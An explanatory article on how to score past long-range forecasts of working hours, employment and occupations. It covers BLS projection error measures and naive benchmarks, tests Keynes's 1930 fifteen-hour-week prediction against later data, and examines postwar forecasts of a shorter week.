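# How accurate past long-range forecasts of work, leisure and occupations have been

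## How a forecast of work can be scored

Long-range forecasts of work are predictions of how long people will work, how many will have jobs, which occupations will grow and what machines will be able to do. Their horizon, the time between making the forecast and the date it refers to, is usually ten years or more. In 1930 the British economist John Maynard Keynes expected a fifteen-hour working week within a century. Government commissions, statistical agencies and computer scientists have since produced many more forecasts, which students use to pick careers, colleges to open and close courses, and legislatures to fund retraining. Many of the target dates have passed, so these forecasts can be checked, but doing so takes more than subtracting one number from another.

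Forecasts of work are hard to score partly because they predict different kinds of things. Working hours are the easiest case, since the length of the working week is a single number that surveys measure. Total employment and unemployment are also single numbers, though they swing with the business cycle. A forecast of employment by occupation consists of hundreds of numbers that have to add up to the whole workforce, and some will be too high and others too low. A forecast of what machines will be able to do doesn't include a number of workers. *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay, 2020) cites a 2012 prediction by Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, that self-driving cars would be widely available within five years. That prediction can be checked against the availability of the cars, but turning it into a forecast of the number of taxi drivers takes further assumptions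 about price, regulation and how many more rides people would buy.

### Forecasts, projections, scenarios and exposure scores

A forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen by a given date. A projection is a calculation of what would follow if certain assumptions held. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the best-known ten-year figures for American occupations, stresses that its figures are projections. It assumes roughly full employment in the target year, no new major war, no pandemic, existing laws and a pace of technological change in line with past experience. If a pandemic then arrives, the arithmetic may have been sound and only the assumption wrong. This is only a partial defence, because a student choosing a career still reads the number as a forecast, and "no pandemic" is itself a claim about the next ten years. It makes sense to score the number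 against what happened and then work out how much of the error came from the assumptions.

A scenario is one of several such calculations, each with its own assumptions and no claim about which will come true. From its 1978–90 projections until the mid-1990s, BLS published a high-growth and a low-growth scenario alongside its main one. It stopped, according to Rosenthal's *The quality of BLS projections* (1999), because few people used the alternatives, and some who did took the gap between high and low for a range of likely outcomes. Scenarios are hard to score because a wide enough set will contain almost any result.

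An exposure score rates how much of an occupation's work a technology could affect. In August 2026 BLS published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which sorts 831 occupations into four bands, from low to very high, by combining five outside measures. Some of these measures estimate whether a language model could save time on a task, and others track what people used chatbots for. BLS warns that a band is not a forecast of growth or decline. The bands are also purely relative, because the method ranks occupations against one another, so some would rank highest however little the technology could do. A researcher can still check whether highly exposed occupations later grew more slowly, as Atalay did with an older index of automation risk, but this tests the added claim that exposure shrinks employment.

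### Measuring the miss

In an example from Rosenthal, who ran the BLS projections office, an occupation has 8,000 workers, a forecaster expects 11,000 at the target date, and the actual number turns out to be 10,000. The level error is the gap between forecast and actual employment as a percentage of actual employment, here 1,000 over 10,000, or 10%. The growth error is the gap between the forecast and actual growth rates, here 37.5% and 25%, or 12.5 percentage points. Both measure the same mistake, and dividing the growth error by one plus the actual growth rate (12.5 ÷ 1.25) gives the level error. One study's growth errors therefore can't be compared directly with another's level errors.

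When a forecast is of a rate, percentage points are usually the safer way to measure its error. *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections* (Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri, 1997) reports that BLS expected 8.3% of white men aged 70 and over to be working or looking for work in 1995, when the actual figure was 11.7%. The forecast was 3.4 percentage points too low, an error equal to 29% of the actual rate. That percentage is large mostly because so few men of that age work.

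There is no agreed threshold for whether a level error of, say, 10% is good. In his introduction to the 1997 evaluation, Rosenthal proposed a practical test, under which an error does not matter if the user would have made the same decision with perfect numbers. This works for one student making one decision, but it can't be used to compare forecasters or to tell which decades were harder to forecast.

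So evaluators compare the forecast with a naive forecast, a simple rule that anyone could have applied at the time. The simplest is "no change". For Rosenthal's occupation that rule gives 8,000, which is 2,000 short of the outcome, an error of 20%. The skill of the real forecast is then

skill = 1 − (forecast error ÷ naive error)

or 1 − (10 ÷ 20) = 0.5. The forecaster removed half the error that the rule would have made. A skill of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means a tie with the rule, and anything negative means that the rule did better.

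Forecasts with similar level errors can differ in skill. In another of Rosenthal's examples, a forecaster expects an occupation of 100,000 to grow to 105,000, but it shrinks to 95,000. The level error is 10.5%, almost the same as in the earlier example. But the no-change rule has an error of only 5.3%, half as large, so the forecast's skill is −1.

The answer depends on the choice of rule, and there is no single correct rule. Wyatt (2010), in *Evaluating the 1996–2006 employment projections*, tried four for occupations: the growth of the previous ten years continues, the growth of the previous five continues, a straight line fitted to the past decade continues, or every occupation keeps its share of a growing total. The last rule gave every occupation growth of 14%. Applied to Rosenthal's 8,000 workers, it gives 9,120, a miss of 8.8%. The forecast of 11,000 had a skill of 0.5 against "no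 change", but its skill against this rule is about −0.14. "No change" in headcount is a weak benchmark when the whole workforce is growing, which is why BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 uses the constant-share rule.

Positive and negative errors can cancel out when averaged over many occupations, so evaluators average the absolute errors. *Estimating Occupational Employment*, a 2026 report from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, tested a rule that extended each occupation's 2009–14 growth in 36 states to 2024. The rule gave average growth of 8.7%, close to the actual 8.3%, but its typical absolute error was 34.7 percentage points and its figures had almost no correlation with actual growth. The average error also depends on how occupations are weighted. In Wyatt's evaluation, the average level error was 31.4% when every occupation counted equally and 17.6% when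 large occupations counted for more, because small occupations are harder to forecast.

Directional accuracy is the share of occupations that a forecaster correctly expected to grow or shrink. Most occupations grow in an expanding economy, so a forecast that all of them will grow can score fairly well. Wyatt's constant-share rule, which makes that forecast, got the direction right for 67.7% of occupations, compared with 66.2% for BLS. A harder test is to predict which occupations will grow faster than the economy as a whole. For 2008–18, BLS got that right 52% of the time, little better than chance.

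Some related measures score only the ranking. A rank correlation compares the forecast order of occupations, from fastest-growing to fastest-shrinking, with the actual order. It runs from −1 (the order reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the order exactly right). A forecast can score well even if every level in it is too low. A careers adviser may need only the ranking.

### Shares and churn

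Scoring shares of employment avoids the problem that a recession in the target year will make nearly every projected level too high, however good the occupational work was. For this reason, Stekler and Thomas (2005) argue in *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* that a single target year is a poor test of levels, and that evaluators should ask whether the structure was right even if the total was wrong. A total can also be right by luck. BLS's 1989 projection of the 2000 labour force missed by only 0.2 million people out of 141 million because the population figures were too low and the expected participation rate was too high, and the two errors nearly cancelled.

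Share error is the sum, over all occupations, of the absolute gaps between forecast and actual shares of employment. Occupational churn is the same sum with the starting shares in place of the forecast ones, so it measures how much the mix of jobs really changed. Take an imaginary economy with three occupations:

| Occupation | Share at start | Forecast share | Actual share | Forecast miss (points) | Actual change (points) |
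|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 50% | 44% | 40% | 4 | 10 |
| Nurses | 30% | 37% | 38% | 1 | 8 |
| Drivers | 20% | 19% | 22% | 3 | 2 |
| Sum | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8 | 20 |

The share error is 8 points and the churn is 20. A forecaster who left all the shares unchanged would have had an error equal to the churn, so the skill here is 1 − (8 ÷ 20), or 0.6. A forecast can get the direction wrong for an occupation's share of employment but right for its number of jobs. The forecaster expected drivers' share to fall, and it rose. But if total employment grew from 1,000 to 1,100, as forecast, the forecaster had expected the number of drivers to rise from 200 to 209. It rose to 242, so the forecast counts as a correct call of growth.

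Some evaluators, including Stekler and Thomas, halve the sum and call the result a dissimilarity index. It is the share of the forecast workforce, 4% in the example, that would have to change occupation to match the actual one. BLS now reports the full sum. Across detailed occupations for 2014–24, the sum was 19.6 points for the BLS forecast and 21.1 for the constant-share rule, which gives BLS a skill of about 0.07.

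Two estimates of churn are comparable only if they use the same categories and the same arithmetic. Churn for that decade, which is also the constant-share rule's error, was 21.1 points across detailed occupations but 11.5 across 22 broad groups, because moves within a group are not counted. *False Alarmism* (2017), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, adds jobs gained to jobs lost and divides by employment at the start. If every occupation grew by 10%, churn would be 10% by that method but zero if measured by shares.

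When occupations' shares of employment change little, a no-change forecast has a small error and leaves a forecaster little to improve on. Deming, Ong and Summers (2025), in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, measured this churn in the United States back to 1880 and found that it was highest between 1940 and 1970 and lowest between 1990 and 2017. Several of the BLS projections that evaluators have compared with naive rules cover that quiet period. A small improvement over a no-change forecast in those years is weak evidence of how the same methods would perform in a decade like the 1940s.

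### What spoils a score

Vague wording is the oldest obstacle to scoring a forecast. Until the mid-1960s, BLS analysts calculated numbers for individual occupations but published only phrases in the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, the agency's career guide. Rosenthal quotes one such phrase, "continued rapid growth is expected". It is hard to say what outcome, short of a decline, would prove that wrong.

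Loose dates cause a similar problem. The first detailed BLS projections gave 1975 as the target but meant some year in the mid-1970s when the assumptions held. Rosenthal uses the same latitude to defend later projections, pointing out that the total for 1995, which was 5.6% too low, would have been less than 1% off if measured against employment two years earlier. Two years may be a fair allowance on an eleven-year projection. But a forecaster who can pick the year afterwards will usually find one that makes the projection look accurate, so a tolerance is much more useful if it is stated before the result is known.

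Changes in occupational categories also make forecasts harder to score. The official survey counted 8.3 million managers in the United States in 1998 and 5.9 million in 2006. Wyatt thinks the most likely cause is a new classification with a stricter definition of a manager, which left BLS with large apparent errors for most managerial jobs. Many occupations can't be scored at all, and Rosenthal could compare between 19% and 70% of the detailed occupations, depending on the set of projections. The excluded occupations are probably not a random sample, since statisticians tend to redraw categories where work has changed most. The way BLS handles new categories also affects the score. For 2012–22 it scored only occupations whose codes matched one to one, and its directional accuracy was 77%. For 2014–24 it mapped the old codes onto the new ones, as its *Methods of Projections Evaluation* describes,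 and got 86%. The Cleveland Fed researchers attribute the rise to the change of method.

A job can also change while its title stays the same. Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020) followed 170 characteristics of American jobs from 2003 and found that changes within occupations outweighed shifts of workers between them. So a forecast could correctly predict the number of workers in every occupation and still miss most of the change in their work.

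The "actual" figures are also estimates. Rosenthal supposes a survey with a standard error of 10%. His occupation of 8,000 workers might then have had 7,200 to 8,800, and the later figure of 10,000 might have been 9,000 to 11,000. If it was 11,000, the forecast was perfect. Growth could have been anywhere from 2% to 53%. Changes in survey methods can also affect the comparison. Fullerton and colleagues note that a 1994 redesign of the main household survey counted more older people as part of the labour force, which made BLS's projections for them look worse.

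Some forecasts change the outcomes they predict. BLS expects policymakers to use its projections when they decide on training and funding. If a projected shortage of nurses persuades a state to train more of them, the shortage may never appear, and the projection will look wrong because the state acted on it. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts, as when talk of a dying trade keeps apprentices away. No formula can separate these effects from plain error without evidence about who acted on the forecast and when.

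Memory also distorts the record. Deming and colleagues note that a study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, which put nearly half of American employment at risk from computers, has over 14,000 citations, although the decade in which it appeared was among the calmest since 1880. Retelling can also shorten a forecast's horizon. Atalay describes the study as concerning the next decade or two, while Deming and colleagues write that the jobs could be "imminently replaced". People tend to forget the kind of projection that is most often right, such as one that a large occupation will grow at about the average rate.

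The forecasts that follow were influential or official in their day, survive in writing, and mostly concern things that somebody later counted. This selection is biased in more than one way. Famous forecasts are bolder than obscure ones, so they probably make forecasters look worse than they were. Lost records may make forecasters look better. Cleveland Fed researchers wanted old projections from all fifty states, found that some had kept none, and recovered 14 of their 36 sets from the Internet Archive. The United States is overrepresented relative to its share of the world's workers, because BLS has published and graded its own projections for decades. Most forecasts from 2025 and 2026 have no outcomes yet, so the main way to judge them is by how earlier forecasts turned out.

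## Keynes's 1930 forecast of a fifteen-hour week

Keynes forecast a fifteen-hour week in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), a short essay he finished as Britain slid into the Great Depression. Setting the slump aside, he asked what economic life would be like in a hundred years. He predicted that living standards in the "progressive countries", meaning Europe and North America, would be four to eight times as high, and that people would need to work very little. He was right about living standards and badly wrong about hours. He inferred the short hours from the higher incomes, so the mistake must lie in that inference.

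### From compound growth to three hours a day

Keynes began with compound growth. In his account, living standards rose and fell for some four thousand years before 1700 without lasting improvement, because there were few important inventions and capital did not accumulate. Then invention and capital accumulation both sped up. He estimated that capital growing at 2% a year would multiply about seven and a half times in a century (the exact figure is 7.2). He also thought it safe to say that technical efficiency was rising by more than 1% a year even in Europe, which temporary obstacles were holding back. American factories had raised output per head by 40% between 1919 and 1925.

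He didn't show how these rates combine to give a four- to eightfold increase. Economists today would make a rough estimate by taking capital's contribution to output as about a third, then adding a third of 2% to 1% to get about 1.7% a year. If the population doesn't grow, that gives a little over a fivefold increase in a century.

Keynes then divided human needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which people feel only because meeting such needs lifts them above their neighbours. He conceded that relative needs might be insatiable, but thought absolute needs might soon be met well enough that people would rather spend their remaining energy on things other than earning. Assuming eightfold growth, the top of his range, he concluded that the human race could solve "the economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, or come within sight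 of solving it, by about 2030.

Keynes proposed the fifteen-hour week as a way to share out the little work that remained as widely as possible, not as an estimate of how much labour the economy would require. He worried that people would not know what to do with themselves, because the habit of work was so deep that "everybody will need to do some work if he is to be contented". Three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, he wrote, "may put off the problem" of idleness "for a great while".

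Keynes assumed there would be no important wars and no important increase in population. He also named four things that would determine the pace of progress: control of population, avoidance of war and civil strife, willingness to leave scientific matters to science, and the rate of saving, which he expected to follow easily from the other three. The Second World War began nine years later, and the world's population has roughly quadrupled since 1930. Although this strictly voids the forecast, it doesn't excuse the error about hours, because the conditions governed how fast incomes would grow, and incomes grew as fast as he expected anyway.

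Keynes also warned of technological unemployment, a "new disease" that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He expected that within his own lifetime agriculture, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the human effort they then took, but he called the resulting unemployment a temporary phase of maladjustment. Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, points out that Keynes neither examined how new uses for labour arise nor considered that demand might be too weak. Two of the sixteen economists who respond to the essay in Pecchi and Piga's *Revisiting Keynes* (2008), Michele Boldrin and David Levine, reject labour-saving technology as the cause of Britain's job losses in the 1930s. Keynes seems not to have used the idea again, and by 1936 he attributed mass unemployment to a shortage of demand. The unemployment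 did prove temporary, but it probably had a different cause from the one he gave in 1930.

### Living standards rose as he expected

The fourfold to eightfold rise in living standards that Keynes forecast over a century requires growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. In *The 15-Hour Week*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2021) puts Britain's real GDP per person in 2011 at 5.15 times its 1931 level, which works out at 2.07% a year. It had passed four times that level during the 1990s, three decades early. Consumption per person, which is closer to what Keynes meant by the standard of life, rose 4.7-fold.

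Britain grew more slowly than most rich countries over those eighty years. American output per person has risen by roughly 2% a year since 1930, also within Keynes's range. Fabrizio Zilibotti's chapter in Pecchi and Piga's collection gives average growth in rich OECD countries of more than 4% a year from 1950 to 1970 and 2.3% from 1970 to 2000, both above Keynes's upper limit.

Keynes's forecast of income growth was harder to make in 1930 than it looks now. Boldrin and Levine point out that British income per head had fallen slightly since the start of the First World War, so extending the recent trend would have meant predicting a century of stagnation. Economists also had no theory of growth to rely on. Keynes's forecast was far more accurate than extending the trend would have been.

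### Hours fell much less

*Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), from JILPT, Japan's public institute for labour research, gives the OECD's newest annual figures, which are for 2024 and cover full-time and part-time workers together. Keynes's fifteen-hour week would come to 780 hours a year over 52 weeks.

| Country | Hours per worker, 1985 | Hours per worker, 2024 | Change | 2024 hours per week, averaged over 52 weeks |
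|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1,613 | 1,512 | −6% | 29.1 |
| United States | 1,882 | 1,796 | −5% | 34.5 |
| Germany | 1,666 | 1,331 | −20% | 25.6 |
| Japan | 2,093 | 1,617 | −23% | 31.1 |

The OECD warns that, because sources differ, these figures are suitable for comparing a country with its own past but not for ranking countries in a single year. This matters little here because no country comes close to 780 hours a year, the equivalent of fifteen hours a week. Germany has the shortest hours in JILPT's list and is still 70% above that level. Hours in Britain were slightly longer in 2024 than in 2010.

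Crafts's figures for men are the best match for scoring Keynes's forecast with the measures used earlier, since Keynes was clearly writing about men's work. British men worked an average of 2,500 hours a year in 1931, or 48.1 a week, and 1,840 in 2011. If annual hours had fallen at a constant percentage rate towards 780 (15 a week) over a century, they would have been about 985 in 2011, so Keynes's forecast was 855 hours too low. A forecast of no change would have been 660 hours too high. His skill against the no-change forecast is therefore about −0.3.

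Keynes could have made a better forecast by extending the longer trend. Zilibotti reports that annual hours per worker fell by almost 30% between 1870 and 1930 in both Europe and the United States. Extending that rate from 1931 gives about 1,550 hours in 2011, roughly 290 too low, and a week of 26 or 27 hours in 2030. Lee Ohanian, another contributor to the collection, argues that the trends of the time could justify Keynes's figure, and hours did fall fastest after 1900. If the whole 30% fall had happened between 1900 and 1930, which overstates the case, continuing at that speed for a century would give a week of 14.6 hours. Keynes's figure is therefore about what you get by assuming that the pace of an exceptional thirty years will last a century.

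Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, examined several sets of records, one covering 25 countries from 1870 to 1998, and found that working hours fell by 0.3% to 0.5% a year. Some of the earliest figures are extrapolations, but better postwar data also show the decline. Hours would have to fall by almost 1.2% a year to get from 48.1 a week to fifteen in a century. At the rate Boppart and Krusell found, the fifteen-hour week would arrive between about 2160 and 2320.

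In the United States, the average worker's week got shorter by about 0.2% a year from 1970 to 2015. Hours per person of working age have still shown no downward trend since 1950, because a much larger share of adults, mainly women, took paid jobs. Keynes wrote about the week of a person in work, and by that measure he had the direction right there too.

### Counting the whole of life

Crafts argues that weekly or yearly figures for working hours leave out the largest change, which is that men now live long enough to retire. He therefore asked how many hours a 20-year-old man could expect to spend in paid work over the rest of his life, and how many on everything else.

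The calculation needs the expected length of retirement. For every age from 50 to 89, Crafts multiplied the chance that a twenty-year-old would live to that age, still be in the labour force and then retire by the number of years he could expect to live afterwards, with a small correction for men who die before they can stop work. Adding up the results gives the expected years of retirement. Crafts allowed eight hours a day for sleep, which leaves 5,844 waking hours a year, and then computed:

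expected hours of paid work = (life expectancy at 20 − expected years of retirement) × annual hours

leisure and home production = (5,844 × life expectancy at 20) − expected hours of paid work

Home production means unpaid work such as cooking, cleaning and childcare. The survival rates come from official life tables, the retirement ages from censuses and labour force surveys, and the hours from a Bank of England historical dataset that Crafts adjusted to cover men only. The main estimates assume that a twenty-year-old expects the death and retirement rates of his own day to stay the same.

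Keynes did not forecast work and leisure over a whole lifetime, so Crafts constructed such a forecast. It assumes a 780-hour working year, universal retirement at 65 and the life table of 1961. Life expectancy in that table is close to the highest that a well-known demographer of the 1930s expected Britain ever to reach.

| Man aged 20 | 1931 | 2011 | Keynes-type forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further years of life | 47.1 | 59.4 | 50.3 |
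| Expected years of retirement | 4.7 | 16.4 | 5.1 |
| Lifetime hours of paid work | 106,100 | 79,175 | 35,233 |
| Lifetime hours of leisure and home production | 169,152 | 267,959 | 258,720 |
| Increase since 1931 | | 58.4% | 53.0% |
| Leisure alone | 156,969 | 223,463 | 245,695 |
| Increase since 1931 | | 42.4% | 56.5% |

British men's lifetime leisure and home production rose by 58.4%, more than Keynes would have expected. About 69% of the extra hours fall in retirement, and three-quarters of the extra retirement comes from lower death rates. Men's expected working life hardly changed, from 42.4 years in 1931 to 43.0 in 2011. Keynes had imagined short working days, but free time before retirement rose by only 21.4%, and more than half of that gain came from holidays, which grew from 2.2 to 5.8 weeks a year.

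In this comparison, the outcome beat Keynes's expectations, but his forecast of a fifteen-hour week was still wrong. He underestimated how much people would work, and anyone using the demography of his day would have underestimated how long they would live. These errors offset each other, as two errors did in the BLS labour force projection for 2000. If men had had the actual life expectancy and retirement of 2011 and also worked fifteen hours a week, their leisure and home production would have risen by about 85%. Paid work fell from 38.5% to 22.8% of waking life, compared with 12% in the Keynes-type forecast.

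The result also weakens when leisure is separated from home production, because much of the extra time went on housework. A man's expected lifetime home production rose from about 12,000 hours to 44,500, as married women took paid jobs and men did more at home. Crafts had no British diaries for 1931 and assumed, in line with American evidence, that men then did half as much housework as in the early 1970s. Other assumptions put the rise in pure leisure between 37% and 48%, always below what Keynes would have forecast. The calculation also leaves out women, whose paid work increased.

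### What the forecast assumes about income and hours

A rise in pay affects working time in two opposite ways. If a worker's hourly wage doubles, she can buy everything she bought before with half the work, and because she is richer she may want more free time. This income effect shortens the week. But an hour off now costs her twice as much in lost pay, which is a reason to work more. This is the substitution effect. In theory, either effect can be larger. Keynes's argument rests almost entirely on the income effect, since people who already have what they need hardly care about the pay they lose by working less.

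The balance between the two shows up in an elasticity, here the percentage change in hours that goes with a 1% rise in income. The one that Keynes's forecast implies follows from his own numbers:

elasticity = ln(15 ÷ 48.1) ÷ ln(income multiple)

Keynes's forecast implies a log change in weekly hours of −1.17. Dividing this by the log change in income gives an income elasticity of hours of −0.56 if income rises eightfold, or −0.84 if it rises fourfold. The −0.56 figure is the fairer reading because Keynes used an eightfold rise in his reasoning. At that elasticity, 10% more income goes with a working week more than 5% shorter.

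Boppart and Krusell estimate an effect less than half as strong. In their model, if productivity is multiplied by γ, hours are multiplied by γ^(−ν), where ν measures how far the income effect outweighs the substitution effect. Most macroeconomic models assume ν = 0, meaning the two effects cancel and hours stay constant as productivity grows. With productivity growing about 2% a year and hours falling 0.4%, ν is about 0.2. Income is productivity times hours, so it is multiplied by γ^(1−ν), and the elasticity of hours with respect to income is −ν ÷ (1 − ν), or about −0.25.

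Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, fitted a model to hours, taxes and wages in poor and rich countries. They found that a 10% higher wage cuts hours by about 1%, which converts to an income elasticity of roughly −0.11. They measure hours per adult, including people without jobs, so their estimate isn't strictly comparable with the others. Crafts's figures for British men from 1931 to 2011 give an elasticity of −0.19. Applying each elasticity to the 1931 working week shows what a forecaster would have predicted for a century later.

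| Source of the elasticity | Elasticity | Week if income rises fourfold | Week if income rises eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes's forecast | −0.84 to −0.56 | 15 hours | 15 hours |
| Boppart and Krusell | −0.25 | 34 hours | 29 hours |
| British men, from Crafts's data | −0.19 | 37 hours | 32 hours |
| Bick and colleagues | −0.11 | 41 hours | 38 hours |

The estimates differ by up to nine hours, but none gives a week below 29 hours. Boppart and Krusell call Keynes's forecast wildly off in size but right in direction, and the table supports them. The same calculation works for any prediction of a short week, including those from the postwar decades and those that accompany AI forecasts in 2025 and 2026.

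### Why people kept working

An elasticity describes Keynes's error but does not explain it. *Revisiting Keynes* offers several explanations, most of which concern his assumption that higher incomes would satisfy people's needs.

Robert Frank and Benjamin Friedman stress that people may tire of more of the same but have been offered new goods since 1930, including air conditioners, televisions, washing machines and home computers. Other contributors add that people spend more on medical care as doctors become able to do more. Jean-Paul Fitoussi doubts that absolute needs stay fixed, since what a person needs to take part in society changes with the society. Keynes's largest mistake seems to have been treating the list of needs as closed. But it is impossible to tell from average hours how much of the shortfall this explains, because status-seeking and a liking for work would also make hours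 fall less as incomes rise.

Keynes himself came closest to the explanation based on status. He granted that relative needs might have no limit but left them out of the rest of his argument. Frank thinks that few people consciously want to outdo their neighbours, but that judgements of quality always depend on comparison, so the demand for better houses, cars and schools never runs out.

Robert Skidelsky, Keynes's biographer, blames inequality for the forecast's error. In Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, he argues that the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. Richard Freeman adds that bigger gaps in pay give people more reason to work long hours to get ahead. Both may be true of recent decades, but most of the gap between Keynes's path and the actual one had opened before the rise in inequality that Skidelsky describes.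 In Crafts's data, the elasticity of British men's hours was −0.18 from 1931 to 1981 and −0.20 from 1981 to 2011.

Many people also like their jobs, or at least the company of their colleagues. Freeman and Edmund Phelps both think Keynes overlooked this, and Phelps adds that economic growth produces more mentally challenging jobs. This would help to explain why highly educated British men did less paid work than men with little education in 1974 but slightly more by 2014. Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos, in *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?*, find that better-paid workers work shorter hours in most countries, but that in the richest countries hours stay flat or rise with the wage.

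Gary Becker and Luis Rayo offer a simpler explanation of the same pattern. Keynes treated the wealthy of his day as a guide to how everyone would one day live, but English gentlemen lived on income from land and investments. Because that income didn't depend on hours worked, it had an income effect, which encourages leisure, but no substitution effect. His grandchildren earned their money by the hour, so as their wages rose, each hour of leisure meant giving up more pay.

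Crafts adds the need to save for retirement as an explanation for long working hours. A man of 65 could expect to live another 11.4 years in 1931 and 18.3 in 2011, so in 2011 he needed about 1.6 times the assets to maintain the same spending. In Crafts's example, going half-time at 55 would cost a man with a pension of two-thirds of his final salary 8.8 years' salary in lost pay and pension with the life expectancy of 1931, and 11 years' salary with that of 2011. This is a good reason for long hours in middle age to go together with long retirements, though Crafts presents it as plausible and doesn't estimate how many hours a week it accounts for.

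Taxes, unions and holiday laws matter most for the differences between rich countries. In the mid-1970s adults in Britain, France and Germany worked 5 to 10% more than Americans, but by about 2000 they worked only 70 to 75% as much. Edward Prescott attributes the change to higher European taxes on labour, and Olivier Blanchard to a European preference for taking productivity gains as free time. Bick and colleagues agree that taxes may be the main influence among rich countries, but in their model income effects account for about 71% of the fall in hours from poor countries to rich ones. Institutions can explain why Germans work less than Americans, but they don't explain most of Keynes's error, since even the German average is more than ten hours above his fifteen-hour week.

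### Whether Keynes meant it

One defence of the essay is that Keynes never meant the fifteen-hour figure as a serious forecast. He first gave the essay as a talk in 1928. His audiences included the essay society of Winchester College, a boys' boarding school, and the Political Economy Club at Cambridge, according to an editorial note printed with the essay. He expanded it for a lecture in Madrid in June 1930. Skidelsky reports that economists have generally regarded it as light entertainment, while Pecchi and Piga believe that Keynes was particularly fond of its ideas. Keynes also wanted to persuade people in a slump that neither revolution nor reaction was the answer, because the underlying trend was good.

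His wording partly supports the defence. He wrote "I would predict" about living standards, but only that a fifteen-hour week "may" put off the problem of idleness. Near the end he warned that the time for the new way of life had not come, and that people would have to go on being driven by avarice for at least another hundred years. That postpones the change in values past 2030, perhaps indefinitely, and makes that part of the forecast almost impossible to score. But even if the talk was meant to provoke, Keynes argued in earnest that people with several times the income of 1930 would decide they had enough, and the defence doesn't apply to that claim.

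## Postwar forecasts of a leisure society

Keynes had argued that richer people would choose to work less, but forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s seldom made that argument. The working week had been shrinking for decades, and they expected this to continue. Newser's *When Did Americans Stop Dreaming of Leisure Time?* reports that in 1950 the Associated Press told parents the year 2000 might bring a 35-hour or even a 20-hour week fixed by law. Angry Bear's *May Day*, a blog post that collects such forecasts, cites a labour economist who in 1949 expected a 20-hour week by 1990, and Clyde Dankert, who in 1961 thought the 30-hour week should be widespread by 1980.

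### The four-day week

Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, told a Senate hearing in 1955 that new technology would make a four-day week possible, according to Capital News Service's *Senators hear the case for cutting Americans' work week to 32 hours* (2024). A year later Vice President Richard Nixon, campaigning for re-election, promised one "in the not too distant future". *Why You Can’t Have a Shorter Workweek* (2017), by the blogger Sandwichman, reports that Nixon had described it as a projection from President Eisenhower's economic policies. When Reuther asked the administration by telegram for a legislative programme to bring it about, Nixon answered that "mere artificial legislation" would not do it. In 1960, when a voter in Michigan asked about the 32-hour week, Nixon said that it was inevitable but not yet possible, because automation had not made industry efficient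 enough to cut hours without cutting production.

How long that would take was a matter of arithmetic. Daniel Seligman, an editor at *Fortune*, calculated in 1954 that since 1929 American workers had taken about 60% of their productivity gains as income and 40% as leisure. Weekly hours then fall each year by roughly

leisure share × productivity growth

or 0.4 × 2.5% = 1%. At that pace a forty-hour week becomes 32 hours in a little over twenty years, and Seligman said about 25. First National City Bank repeated the exercise in 1957 with the split of 1909–41 and got 31 years. If workers took every gain as free time, it would need only eight.

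Both forecasters were right about productivity growth, which Angry Bear puts at 2.4% a year from 1954 to 1979 and 2.2% from 1957 to 1988, but wrong about how much of the gains workers would take as leisure. The economic historian Robert Whaples reports an estimate that annual hours per American worker fell by 10.7% between 1950 and 1979, or 0.4% a year, so workers took about a sixth of the gains as leisure. Seligman based his 40% on a period that began just before the Depression, when hours fell because there was too little work. The bank's period also included the Depression, as well as the years around the First World War, when American workers won the eight-hour day.

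Whaples also gives weekly hours as workers themselves reported them to census and survey takers, which he thinks may be the most accurate series.

| Forecast | Target year | Forecast week | Reported week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour economist, 1949 | 1990 | 20 hours | 39.2 hours (1988) |
| Seligman, 1954 | 1979 | 32 hours | 39.8 hours (1980) |
| First National City Bank, 1957 | 1988 | 32 hours | 39.2 hours (1988) |
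| Dankert, 1961 | 1980 | 30 hours | 39.8 hours (1980) |

A forecaster who had repeated the 1950 figure of 42.7 hours would have been off by three or four hours, less than half the smallest error in the table. A few people doubted the trend. Dankert himself wrote in 1964 that the leisure society was still a good many years off. In 1970 *Fortune*'s Gilbert Burck expected that "we'll probably have to work as hard as ever" for a long time, as the magazine recalled in *The leisure revolution that never came* (2014).

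### The Senate and the 14-hour week

The most quoted forecast of the period is a 14-hour work week by 2000, attributed to a US Senate subcommittee in 1965. The Correspondent's *The solution to just about everything* gives a typical version, in which a Senate committee report from the mid-1960s projected a 14-hour week and at least seven weeks off a year. No record of this forecast from 1965 has turned up, only later retellings.

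The nearest thing in the Senate's own papers dates from June 1967. The Duke University economist Juanita Kreps gave evidence to a subcommittee on retirement, and her statement is printed in the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Retirement and the Individual* (1967). She drew on a study that she and Joseph Spengler had written for a federal commission on automation. It took a private planning body's projection of economic growth of just over 4% a year, under which output per head would rise from $3,181 in 1965 to about $5,800 in 1985. Kreps then asked what would happen if Americans held output per head at the 1965 level and took all the growth as free time. The forty-hour week would shrink in proportion:

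40 × (3,181 ÷ 5,802) ≈ 22 hours

Alternatively, people could work 27 weeks a year or retire at 38. She added that none of this was likely. She estimated that if a third of the growth went to leisure, the working week might be about 37½ hours in 1980, with one more week of holiday. That was two hours shorter than the reported week, but much closer than the other forecasts.

Extending Kreps's first calculation by another fifteen years at the same growth rate gives a 14.0-hour week in 2000. The famous figure may come from this arithmetic, or an earlier version of it, without the condition or Kreps's own disbelief. The match could be a coincidence, and it doesn't explain the seven weeks off, since Kreps treated shorter weeks and longer holidays as alternatives. But Kreps was calculating what the economy would allow, and the retellings present the result as a forecast of what people would do.

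### Fourastié's 40,000 hours

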